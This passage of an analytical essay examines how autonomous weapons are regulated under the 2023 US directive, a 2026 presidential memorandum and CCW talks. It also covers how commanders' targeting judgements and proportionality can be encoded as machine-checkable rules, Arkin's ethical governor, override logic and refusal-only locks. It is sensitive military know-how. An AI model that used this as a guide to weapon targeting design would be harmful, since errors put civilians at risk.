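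The phrase "specific target groups" can exempt a weapon from senior review. Suppose a navy wants a missile for use against groups of patrol boats. The crew learns that five enemy boats are sailing together 100 kilometres away and fires at them. A particular flotilla is a specific target group, so the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it selects which of the five to hit first. Its seeker switches on near the boats' expected position, which the directive allows if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen boats are in view at that moment. The missile counts as semi-autonomous even if a ferry is also in view.

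If the navy wanted the same missile to attack any boat of that class in a strait, the missile would count as autonomous and need both rounds of senior review. A programme manager can avoid the reviews by limiting the missile's intended use to flotillas that a crew has chosen, without changing the seeker or the software. A missile with a second mode meant for free search would still need review, but the requirement depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, whereas the Geneva characterisation depends on what a system can do.

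Commanders need specific approval to use the missile for free search, so the limit has some force. The directive does not require a lock that disables free search, though one would give testers something to check.

### The case against the directive and the case for it

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, argued that it could help the development of these weapons instead of adequately controlling it. The wider exemptions and the missing rule on lost communications give that argument some support. The waiver also gives it some support, because it lets one official set aside the senior review for a reason the directive doesn't define.

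Defenders of the revised directive emphasise its clarity. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision turned a vague process into "a clear procedure you can actually do", with a flow chart and a working group that programmes can consult. Lawfare considered it an important step in balancing the speed of adoption with safety. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Defenders can also point to the requirement that anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, so a commander cannot treat the machine as the responsible party.

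Both sides largely agree that the revision makes approval easier to obtain. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was probably meant as a "green light" to managers, who would now know which criteria they had to meet. Klare also wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that the revision seemed designed to bring such weapons into the arsenal. A clear procedure is good for safety if it also stops bad designs, but there is little public evidence on whether this one does. Breaking Defense could not determine in 2023 whether any weapon had ever been through the review.

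### The 2026 update and the proposals for it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December 2026, no revised text appears to be public, so any changes are unknown. Designers outside the department still have to work from the 2023 version.

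The memorandum's main aim is to speed up AI adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A munition that nobody can contact after launch does not fit that definition well, unless correcting it before the next mission counts as corrective action.

Another passage of the memorandum affects who may control an interlock. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. In February, according to Just Security, the Pentagon had been in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over issues that included the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. An interlock that only the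 manufacturer could unlock would probably conflict with the memorandum, but one that the manufacturer built and the military controlled would not.

The Just Security article says the update should specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. In its earlier example, if drones hunt down the scattered tanks and break the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target is responsible. The article also proposes that the directive cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, because their category is unclear.

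In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would go further and extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For example, a command program might assign a vehicle to each of thirty drones. Each drone attacks only the vehicle it was given, so each looks semi-autonomous. But the directive defines an operator as a person, so the program's choice should not count as an operator's selection. However, the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a programme office might argue that the software only does planning.

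The CSIS proposal would close that gap, and designers would have to put interlocks in the command program as well as the drones. But the proposal's scope is hard to limit. Bondar and Mande would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a tool that only ranks intelligence reports. Reviewing all such software would also slow the rapid adoption they recommend.

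The department is meanwhile under pressure to field more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin initial operations. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, but having to report every refusal, and not every approval, gives officials a reason to approve requests.

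Congress could put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would codify the existing review and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but would spell out more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation, and fail-safe mechanisms would have to enable manual control. Designers would struggle to meet those conditions in a munition with no radio link.

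The draft would also require a central database of failures and near misses, and records of the data and logic used to select targets, which is close to the traceability that the Geneva report dropped. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

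## Writing a targeting judgement as a fixed rule

Under both the Geneva list and the US directive, somebody has to turn what a commander wants into limits a machine can check. Suppose a commander plans to fly helicopters through a valley at dawn, but the enemy has moved air-defence vehicles into it. The commander tells the staff to destroy enough air defences for the helicopters to get through, and to keep away from the villages.

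The staff have a fictional loitering munition with two small warheads that it can release separately, so it can strike twice, whereas a Harpy can strike only once. They program it to strike one type of air-defence vehicle (type A) at most twice, inside a box 20 km long and 10 km wide and within 40 minutes of launch, unless they recall it.

### From an order to a rule

For an object *x*, at *t* minutes after launch, the rule looks like this, where *n* is the number of warheads already released and ∧ means "and":

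$$\text{permit}(x,t) = (t \le 40) \land (x \text{ is in the box}) \land (n < 2) \land (\text{no recall received}) \land (x \text{ is type A})$$

This is a conjunction, a statement that is true only if every part of it is true. If any part is false, the interlock blocks the strike. Each condition stands in for part of the commander's order, and each leaves something out:

| The commander's order | Condition in the rule | Measured or inferred? | What the condition leaves out |
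|---|---|---|---|
| "At dawn" | At most 40 minutes since launch | Measured | Whether the helicopters are still coming |
| "The valley" | The target is in the box | Measured | Who else is in the box |
| "Enough for the helicopters to get through" | Fewer than two warheads released | Measured | Whether the strikes opened a way through |
| The commander's power to call it off | No recall received | Measured | Whether jamming has blocked a recall |
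| "The air defences" | The target is type A | Inferred | Other models, and whether this vehicle still serves the enemy |
| "Keep away from the villages" | None | | The whole instruction |

The staff could turn the last instruction into more lines on the map by cutting the villages out of the box, but that would not protect a family driving between villages.

Even the measured conditions involve choices that the order did not settle. A munition inside the box can hit a vehicle outside it, so the rule has to test the target's position, which the munition calculates from its own position and the angle of its camera. If a warhead takes 20 seconds to fall, somebody must decide whether the 40 minutes end at release or at impact.

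A machine cannot directly check the condition "*x* is type A". A classifier produces a score, say between 0 and 1, so engineers replace the condition with a threshold such as "the score for type A is at least 0.9". Raising the threshold blocks more mistaken strikes but also more correct ones.

The rule doesn't mention the helicopters, so if bad weather cancels their flight ten minutes after the weapon is launched, every condition stays true. The law takes more account of an attack's purpose. As the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Destroying the vehicle would probably still offer some advantage after the cancellation, but perhaps not enough to justify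 endangering people nearby.

### What a vehicle profile leaves out

For type A, the proxy indicators might be hull length, a rotating radar dish and a characteristic signal. A profile built from them can approximate a vehicle type quite well, because vehicles of the same model look alike when they leave the factory.

A fixed rule works much less well when an object's legal status depends on its use, as with a lorry that carries shells one week and flour the next.

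Judgements about people are even harder to write as fixed rules. The ICRC points out that no single gesture is legally agreed to mean surrender. France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards enemy lines to get help. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce these assessments to numbers in a target profile, which is one reason it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

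The example munition targets only vehicles, and its rule contains nothing about their crews. If the crew of a type A vehicle stop, climb out and raise their hands, all five conditions remain true. The vehicle may still be a lawful target, but nobody may target the crew once they have surrendered. A designer could add a condition that blocks a strike when people are visible outside the vehicle. This would protect a surrendering crew, but it would also protect a crew loading missiles, and the enemy would soon learn to keep someone standing outside.

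### Putting numbers on proportionality

The obvious way to encode proportionality is to give civilian harm and military advantage a number each and compare them. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, designed a framework that does this. It scores each possible attack for military advantage and for incidental harm, and uses a ratio, *p*, to separate excessive from acceptable harm. In simplified form, an attack passes if

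$$\text{expected harm} \le p \times \text{expected advantage}$$

Suppose the staff score the destruction of one type A vehicle as 10 and the expected harm to a nearby farm as 4. If *p* is 0.5, the limit is 5 and the attack passes. If *p* is 0.3, the limit is 3 and the interlock blocks it. The law does not set the scores or the ratio. If a different officer had scored the vehicle as 15, the limit would be 4.5 and the attack would pass even with the stricter ratio of 0.3.

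The scores also depend on events outside the box. The ICRC accepts that when loitering munitions attack radars as part of a larger air operation, a commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. So the vehicle might score 10 because of the helicopters, and much less if their flight is cancelled.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that while all commanders would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, it is much less clear how to compare a farmer's death with a health worker's, or the loss of a museum with the loss of a hotel that has civilians inside. Reasonable commanders can disagree about the same attack. The researchers reply that commanders could not explain the exact weights they use either, and that the law accepts a judgement as long as it is not unreasonable. They suggest that a broader framework could help infer the weights from many past cases.

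This is a fair argument against demanding more precision from a machine than from a person. But a commander weighs one attack at a time, whereas the staff would have to choose one set of weights in advance for every farm and road in the valley. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military use of AI "mechanises" and "objectivises" the law of targeting, whose terms are often relatively open to interpretation. A fixed *p* would be a clear example of this.

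A designer can avoid the comparison by blocking any strike when the sensors detect people or buildings within, say, 100 metres. This is stricter than the law, which allows some civilian harm. Sari notes that breaking off an attack at any sign of possible collateral harm demands less of the technology but severely limits the weapon's usefulness. Avoiding all damage to civilian objects is also harder than avoiding harm to civilians, since most places in a farmed valley are close to a fence, a crop or a power line. The system must also infer from sensor data whether people or buildings are nearby, and a camera cannot see a family asleep indoors.

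Precautions are easier to encode, at least in part, because limits on time and area are themselves precautions. But the ICRC maintains that a technical feature, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon, does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. If the staff could have used another weapon that let someone intervene before the strike to prevent harm, the law might have required them to use it, however well made the interlock was.

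One of the precautions requires an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one where a strike is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the munition finds three type A vehicles and has two warheads. The fixed rule permits a strike on any of them but does not rank them, so the munition might attack the one beside a road because it detected that one first.

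### Narrow and broad profiles

An air-defence unit often includes separate radar, command and reloading vehicles, and the reloading vehicles may be little more than lorries with cranes. The staff might therefore prefer a broader profile, such as "any vehicle carrying missiles". This would match more of the unit's vehicles, but also more of the valley's other lorries. A narrower profile could require both the shape of a type A vehicle and its radar signal. This would exclude nearly all lorries, but also any type A vehicle with its radar switched off.

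The ICRC illustrates the difference with two profiles. A merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile built from the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of military submarine. But if soldiers are driving repurposed utility trucks, a profile of those trucks will also match utility trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that the missing context hardly matters if the weapon attacks only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, in places without civilians. A warship, for example, does not switch between military and civilian status. The ICRC largely agrees and wants a treaty to require both limits. In August, the ICRC objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the Geneva draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. It said that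 earlier versions, including the December text, had contained this restriction, and asked the group to restore it.

The reply is a good one. If type A vehicles are the only vehicles in an empty desert, the five conditions cover nearly everything a lawyer would ask about. Three gaps remain:

- "By nature" describes the vehicle and not the classifier's opinion of it, so a misidentified lorry gets no protection from the restriction.
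- A match with type A does not establish whose vehicle it is. Both armies may use the same model, and a retired one may be standing outside a museum.
- Somebody has to establish that there are no civilians, and the answer can expire. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 40 km in 40 minutes, twice the length of the box, so a car that was nowhere near the valley at launch can be next to the target when the warhead lands.

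A team that has drafted a rule can look for such gaps by testing it against scenarios other people have invented. UNIDIR's *Field Manual* (2026) is designed as a catalogue of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about compliance with IHL.

### Who selects the target

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that people and the machine both select the target, because selection is a series of filters. In NATO's planned targeting, the alliance's governing council first approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts find and describe candidates, and others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. A formal review then examines whether each candidate is a lawful target. The commander approves a prioritised list, and the attacking unit must positively identify the target just before firing. If an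 unexpected target appears, staff apply much the same criteria in a shorter process.

The example munition does only the last part of this work. People decided to attack air defences, chose type A and drew the box. The munition then selects one type A vehicle inside it. Sari expects autonomous weapons to do only this last part for the foreseeable future, because a weapon has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters.

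The Geneva definition lists "identify" and "select" as separate functions, which Sari considers a mistake. The word "identify" has had at least five meanings in the talks:

- detecting that something is there;
- confirming that an object is the particular one somebody chose;
- matching an object against a stored profile;
- building the profile before the mission;
- classifying an object legally as something that may be attacked.

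The example's classifier matches objects against a profile. If its specification says the munition "shall identify military objectives", a lawyer could read this as a promise that the munition will make legal classifications.

Delegations also disagreed about whether a weapon must perform all the listed functions itself to count as autonomous. If it must, and "select" means only the final approval, a weapon would fall outside the definition whenever a person approved its proposals, even without scrutiny. Sari would drop "identify" and let "select" cover the whole process of narrowing down targets. Governments could then focus on which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the system.

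### Verifying the vehicle, not the type

The duty of target verification comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, and also binds states as customary law. Sari divides it into four elements, which apply to the valley as follows:

- *Gathering information.* The staff study reconnaissance pictures before launch, and the munition's sensors collect more data over the valley.
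- *Assessing reliability.* The staff check how old and how trustworthy the pictures are. The munition compares the classifier's score with the threshold.
- *Legal characterisation.* Lawyers and officers decide that type A vehicles are military objectives.
- *Individuation.* Somebody or something confirms that the particular object about to be hit is one to which those findings apply.

An engineer would benefit if the law stated how reliable an identification must be, but countries use different standards. Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief, which rules out attacks based on speculation. Norway's standard comes closest to a numerical threshold, a probability slightly over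 0.5, but a classifier's score is not necessarily a probability.

Sari considers the search for a fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause. A fixed threshold of 0.9, however, applies equally in an empty orchard and beside a bus stop. The designer could write a separate threshold for each kind of place, but the system would then have to infer more conditions.

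Sari's central point is that the duty to verify applies to the actual object, because the treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", not the category they belong to. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, somebody still has to establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari finds the same approach in military manuals and court judgments. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

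The duty also continues until the attack. Britain's manual, for example, tells staff to keep reviewing target lists, because an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation has moved. The duty is to do what is feasible, since the treaty's negotiators rejected an absolute duty to get the answer right. An attacker therefore breaks the rule by skipping a feasible check, but not necessarily by making an honest mistake.

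When the staff launch the munition, they have settled the legal status of type A but do not yet have a particular vehicle to single out. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty at activation.

### Two ways to divide the work

Sari tests this account on two simplified configurations based on real weapons. In the first, modelled on the Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build a library of their signals and set how closely a signal must match. The munition then gathers signals in its area, checks each one against the library and determines that a particular emitter is one of those radars.

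Sari regards the Harpy's share as modest for two reasons. The Harpy recognises a target by its hostile radar signal, the feature that defines the target category, so it applies the staff's legal decision fairly directly. It also attacks as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to track the target for long. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

The second configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that can recognise targets in camera images. In normal use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. According to Rafael, the user's policy determines whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for two categories of target, mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery, without knowing where any of them are. It would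 classify what it found, rank the matches if there were several, divide its attacks among them and track each chosen target until impact.

People would still decide which categories are lawful targets, but the machine would do more of the verification. It would use learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. It would also have to confirm that the vehicle it is about to hit is the one it classified a minute earlier, even if that vehicle had since driven behind a barn. If it adjusted its profiles or thresholds by itself, it would start to change the legal characterisation.

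The valley munition falls between these two. Like the Harpy configuration, it has one category and a rule it cannot change. But if it recognises type A mainly by shape, its match is as indirect as the second configuration's, and a convincing inflatable decoy might satisfy the rule. Adding the radar signal as a sixth condition would make it more like the Harpy, but it would then miss every vehicle with its radar off.

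In both configurations, the weapon chooses its target after launch, so the proportionality assessment must also wait until then. An operator could make the assessment, but would need pictures from the munition, a working link and enough time. The weapon could make it instead, but Sari notes that almost everyone agrees proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and considers current systems too unsophisticated to apply it. The remaining option is a condition that blocks the strike whenever the sensors detect something civilian nearby.

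### Before launch or at the strike

The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon acts without people once it is active, so they must make that determination beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. As support, it cites the 1996 CCW protocol on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

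On this view, the commander must ensure at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. For the valley, the assessment must cover everything in 200 square kilometres for 40 minutes. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits, so it wants governments to restrict targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

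Sari objects that the ICRC does not make clear which part of verification it reserves for people. Matching sensor data against a profile is part of how the attacker meets a legal duty, even though it looks like a technical task. If people must complete every legal determination before launch, including the one about the specific vehicle, then no weapon that finds its own target could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, because it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Sari argues that the ICRC must therefore give up its claim that nobody may ever delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

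This argument is strong for the valley but weaker for Phalanx on the open sea, where a judgement about all possible strikes already covers the next one. Nobody could make that judgement about a valley with roads and farms unless it was first closed and cleared.

The two positions are also closer than they look. The ICRC thinks the commander's duties continue after launch. It wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time, and it requires them to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Sari also limits when people can hand verification over to a machine. If an operator can feasibly check a target, and would do so more reliably than the machine, he thinks the duty requires the operator's involvement, other things being equal. But if waiting would lose most of the military advantage, Sari would allow a capable machine to carry out all four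 elements, provided that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

Under the ICRC's view, the rule would rely mainly on the measured conditions. The staff would have to shrink the box and the time until they could vouch for everything inside. They might end up with one orchard for ten minutes, after scouts had confirmed that it held only type A vehicles and no civilians. The classifier would still matter, but mostly as a backup.

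Sari's view puts more weight on the inferred condition. Comparing a score with a threshold becomes part of the legal verification, so it has to meet the standard that the law sets for people. The machine or an operator must deal with anything the rule leaves out, such as a crew that is surrendering. Under the ICRC's view, the staff should not launch with the rule as written, because they cannot vouch for the whole valley. Under Sari's, whether they should launch depends on how well the munition recognises type A, how it handles civilians near the target, and whether someone at headquarters could have looked at the picture before the warhead fell.

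## Checking each shot in software

A rule like the one for the valley has to be applied before each strike. The usual proposal is a governor, a separate program between the targeting system and the weapon that checks each proposed use of force against encoded rules and blocks whatever they do not permit. If the rule were part of the targeting software instead, a bug or careless update there could also break the rule.

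Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea with US Army funding in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He named the "ethical governor" after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. The 2007 report described its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, 2008). When the book came out, Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009) still described the governor as being in its first stages.

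### How Arkin's governor decides

Suppose an armed drone's targeting software finds some vehicles and proposes to attack them. The governor then works through four steps:

1. *Evidence.* It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The drone's perception software supplies a certainty score for what the target is, and the governor accepts the identification only if the score passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
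2. *Prohibitions.* It tests every active prohibition. Some encode the law of war and stay in place from one mission to the next. Others come from the mission's rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when its members may fire. A single prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack.
3. *Obligations.* At least one rule must positively require the attack, for example an order to attack enemy convoys. If none does, the governor blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it.
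4. *Collateral damage.* It looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of harm to everything else.

For a proposed attack *a*, with prohibitions *F*, obligations *O*, a collateral damage test *P*, and ¬ and ∨ meaning "not" and "or", this comes to:

$$\text{permit}(a) = \lnot F_1(a) \land \dots \land \lnot F_m(a) \land \big(O_1(a) \lor \dots \lor O_n(a)\big) \land P(a)$$

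If any part is false, the governor blocks the attack, the drone continues its mission, and the operator learns which rule blocked it. The governor repeats the whole calculation each time the targeting software proposes an attack.

The third step matters because a system that checks only a list of prohibitions will allow anything the list's writers forgot. If nobody thought to prohibit attacks on pumping stations, a system with only the second step would allow them. Arkin's design also requires that someone has ordered attacks on that kind of target. The system therefore holds fire by default, and investigators can trace the order behind an attack to a person.

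In the fourth step, the governor searches for a weapon and release point that would cause acceptable harm. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, discards every release point that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage from each of the others. It then checks the least harmful option against a table of how much collateral damage each level of military importance justifies. In the prototype's table, level 1, the lowest, justifies none, level 2 justifies a low amount, and level 5 justifies even a high amount. If the harm is too great for the target's level, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no available weapon is acceptable.

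The table has the same weakness as the ratio *p* in the valley example, because the law sets neither the levels nor the limits. Whoever marks a target as level 5 in effect removes the collateral damage limit, although the prohibitions still apply.

### Overriding the governor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described how people could overrule the governor, either to stop an attack or to force one it has blocked. An operator can stop an attack with one action at the console. Forcing one takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. The paper generally recommends against forcing attacks and suggests leaving the option out, so that the system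 "can only err on the side of not firing".

The paper combines the governor's decision and the override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor decided. A weapon that copied this literally could fire when the governor forbids it. For example, the governor might permit an attack on a convoy, and the operator might stop it with an override that stays switched on. If the convoy then drives up to a hospital, the governor changes its output to "do not fire", but the override reverses that too, and the weapon can fire beside the hospital.

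The two-person rule would prevent this, but only if the software never confuses the two kinds of override. Separate signals are safer:

$$\text{fire} = (\text{governor permits} \lor \text{two people authorise}) \land \lnot\,\text{stop}$$

With this version a stop always wins, and a designer who wants no forced attacks can delete the middle term.

The same paper describes a "responsibility advisor", a program the operator must go through before the mission. It checks the operator's identity and date of training, then lists missions a commander has already approved. The operator reads the obligations to use force one at a time, along with news accounts of similar cases, and clicks to accept each obligation. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types a name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to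 the governor.

The advisor was Arkin and colleagues' reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. They answered that people can accept responsibility openly and in advance. But an operator can type their name without understanding the rules, and the radar beside the farmhouse would still surprise them.

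### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. The first scenario drew on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, the drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery inside its kill zone. Its basic control software, which the researchers had set to attack any enemy it identified, proposed a strike. The governor blocked the strike because of a rule protecting cultural property.

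In the second scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. Attacking convoys was obligatory, so the governor searched for a release point. It found one from which a 500-pound bomb would damage neither building, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

The researchers invented the weapon figures, but the figures show why a rule's exact wording matters. In one table, the bomb damages structures up to 500 feet away and can injure civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A rule that only keeps hospitals outside the 500-foot radius can still leave their patients within range of injury. The casualty estimate has to account for those patients, and its accuracy is limited by the data on who is inside.

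These simulations tested whether the governor reached the intended decision when its facts were correct. The researchers stated their assumption that machines would eventually identify targets accurately enough. The two scenarios therefore provide no evidence about how the governor would perform with decoys, outdated maps or a camera that mistakes a school bus for a lorry. They also did not compare the governor's decisions with those of soldiers.

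In the even smaller test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Later experiments would have to test whether it made real operators more likely to obey the law. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand a project like this to the Defense Department get "little or no feedback" afterward.

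### Rules of engagement that a machine can read

Arkin's group wrote its rules by hand in simple logic. Recent projects have tried more general formats, partly because language models can now help plan military operations. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a standard file that accompanies an AI system and lists what the system may do. Its defence example covers an assistant that plans missions for a coalition's drones. The file forbids any autonomous use of physical force and requires a person to decide on every target, checks against hitting friendly forces, and a permanent record of overrides. The exercise showed that the format could hold such rules without changes to its structure, but not that an assistant would obey them in the field.

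These rules are fairly easy to enforce because they mostly concern the kind of command and who approved it. Software can distinguish a "fire" command from a "take a picture" command without interpreting what is on the ground.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses ten much harder rules to constrain a language model that manages a military checkpoint. The system retrieves relevant rules for the model, and a second language model helps check the first model's decisions. One rule forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Another limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects that noncombatants are present, and a third makes defensive monitoring the default when intent is ambiguous. Operators cannot override the rules, so the system has no equivalent of Arkin's two-person authorisation.

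A soldier could follow these instructions, but a small logical checker could not apply most of them. A rule against pursuing people beyond the perimeter without authorisation depends mainly on position and a permission, but "hostile intent" is very far from a measurable condition. The second language model can interpret the phrase, but the same evidence might mislead both models, and engineers cannot yet prove that the second will apply the phrase correctly. Numbering and ranking the rules makes it easier to find out which one the system applied, but does not help establish whether a driver who accelerates is attacking or has panicked.

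Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the most elaborate version in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They would register each AI system, tie it to a legally responsible person or organisation, and attach legal instructions that run as code. A "legal interlock" then checks each act against those instructions before the system can carry it out. If the instructions do not resolve a matter, the interlock can escalate it to a named person. For a military mission, the rules of engagement become clauses in the plan, and the use of force can require an "allow" from the interlock of every designated officer.

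Requiring several approvals guards against a single officer's mistake or a stolen code, but adds less protection against false information about the battlefield. If three officers' interlocks all use the same classifier score, all three will approve the same misidentified lorry. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

### Weapons that only refuse

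Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought Arkin was attempting too much, because a program that reasons about proportionality and everything else a weapon may do can go wrong in many ways. They proposed "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, in which a person aims the weapon in the ordinary way but the weapon can refuse to attack if it unexpectedly detects something the law protects, such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender.

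In one of their examples, a guided bomb strikes a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. A MinAI bomb could recognise the train and abort. People would already have decided whether the bridge was a military objective and how much harm destroying it would justify, so the bomb would only have to follow a few hard-coded rules. Like Arkin's governor without the third and fourth steps, it could block an attack but not justify one.

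A defender could exploit this check by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz reply that abusing a protected symbol is already illegal, and that the attacker can ask the Red Cross whether the lorry is one of its own. They also limit refusals to *unexpected* symbols, so the weapon does not refuse to fire if planners already know about the cross and have judged it fake.

This exception is reasonable, but it narrows what the lock can prevent. The lock corrects missing information better than bad judgement. It protects a clinic that the planners did not know about, but not one that they knew about and wrongly dismissed as a ruse. It also does little for people who carry no symbol, such as a family in a car.

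An enemy could attack the recognition software too. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which subtle markings made a program misidentify stop signs as speed-limit signs, and another in which a different type of program identified the same signs correctly. Researchers have since used printed stickers and patches to fool that second type as well. Galliott and Scholz propose publishing the recognition software and its training images so that others could find and fix such weaknesses. Publication would also help attackers, but if the program can only block shots, an attack would most likely let a lawful target escape. The exception is a disguise that hides a real red cross from the program, because the weapon would then act as it would have without the lock.

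### Borrowing a safeguard from aviation

Aircraft engineers have a more general version of the governor, called run-time assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. If it is, the monitor hands control to a basic, thoroughly tested fallback. Only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the highest scrutiny, so the main controller can be as complex as its designers like.

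The US Air Force began fitting such a system to F-16 fighters in 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it is too late to recover, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. In 2016 it rescued a student who had blacked out in a tight turn over Arizona. The designers ranked avoiding collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots would have been tempted to switch off a system that often took control unnecessarily, and operators would be tempted to do the same with a targeting lock that blocked too many lawful attacks.

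The F-16's monitor mainly needs measurements such as position, speed and height, and its terrain map stays accurate because mountains don't move. Its fallback, climbing, is almost always right because it is better than hitting the ground, whatever the mission.

A weapon has no fallback as good as that. Holding fire is safe for the farmhouse, but if Phalanx doesn't fire at a real missile, the ship's crew may die. Even when a loitering munition is clearly right to refuse a strike, it has to take its live warhead somewhere.

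Designers can still copy the F-16's check that the fallback remains possible. Suppose a warhead from the valley munition takes 20 seconds to fall and can steer to an empty field until 8 seconds before impact. The monitor should permit its release only if such a field is within reach, and should keep checking the target until the warhead can no longer be diverted. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 133 metres in the last 8 seconds, so a vehicle could still enter the danger area too late for the monitor to divert the warhead.

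### What a proof would establish

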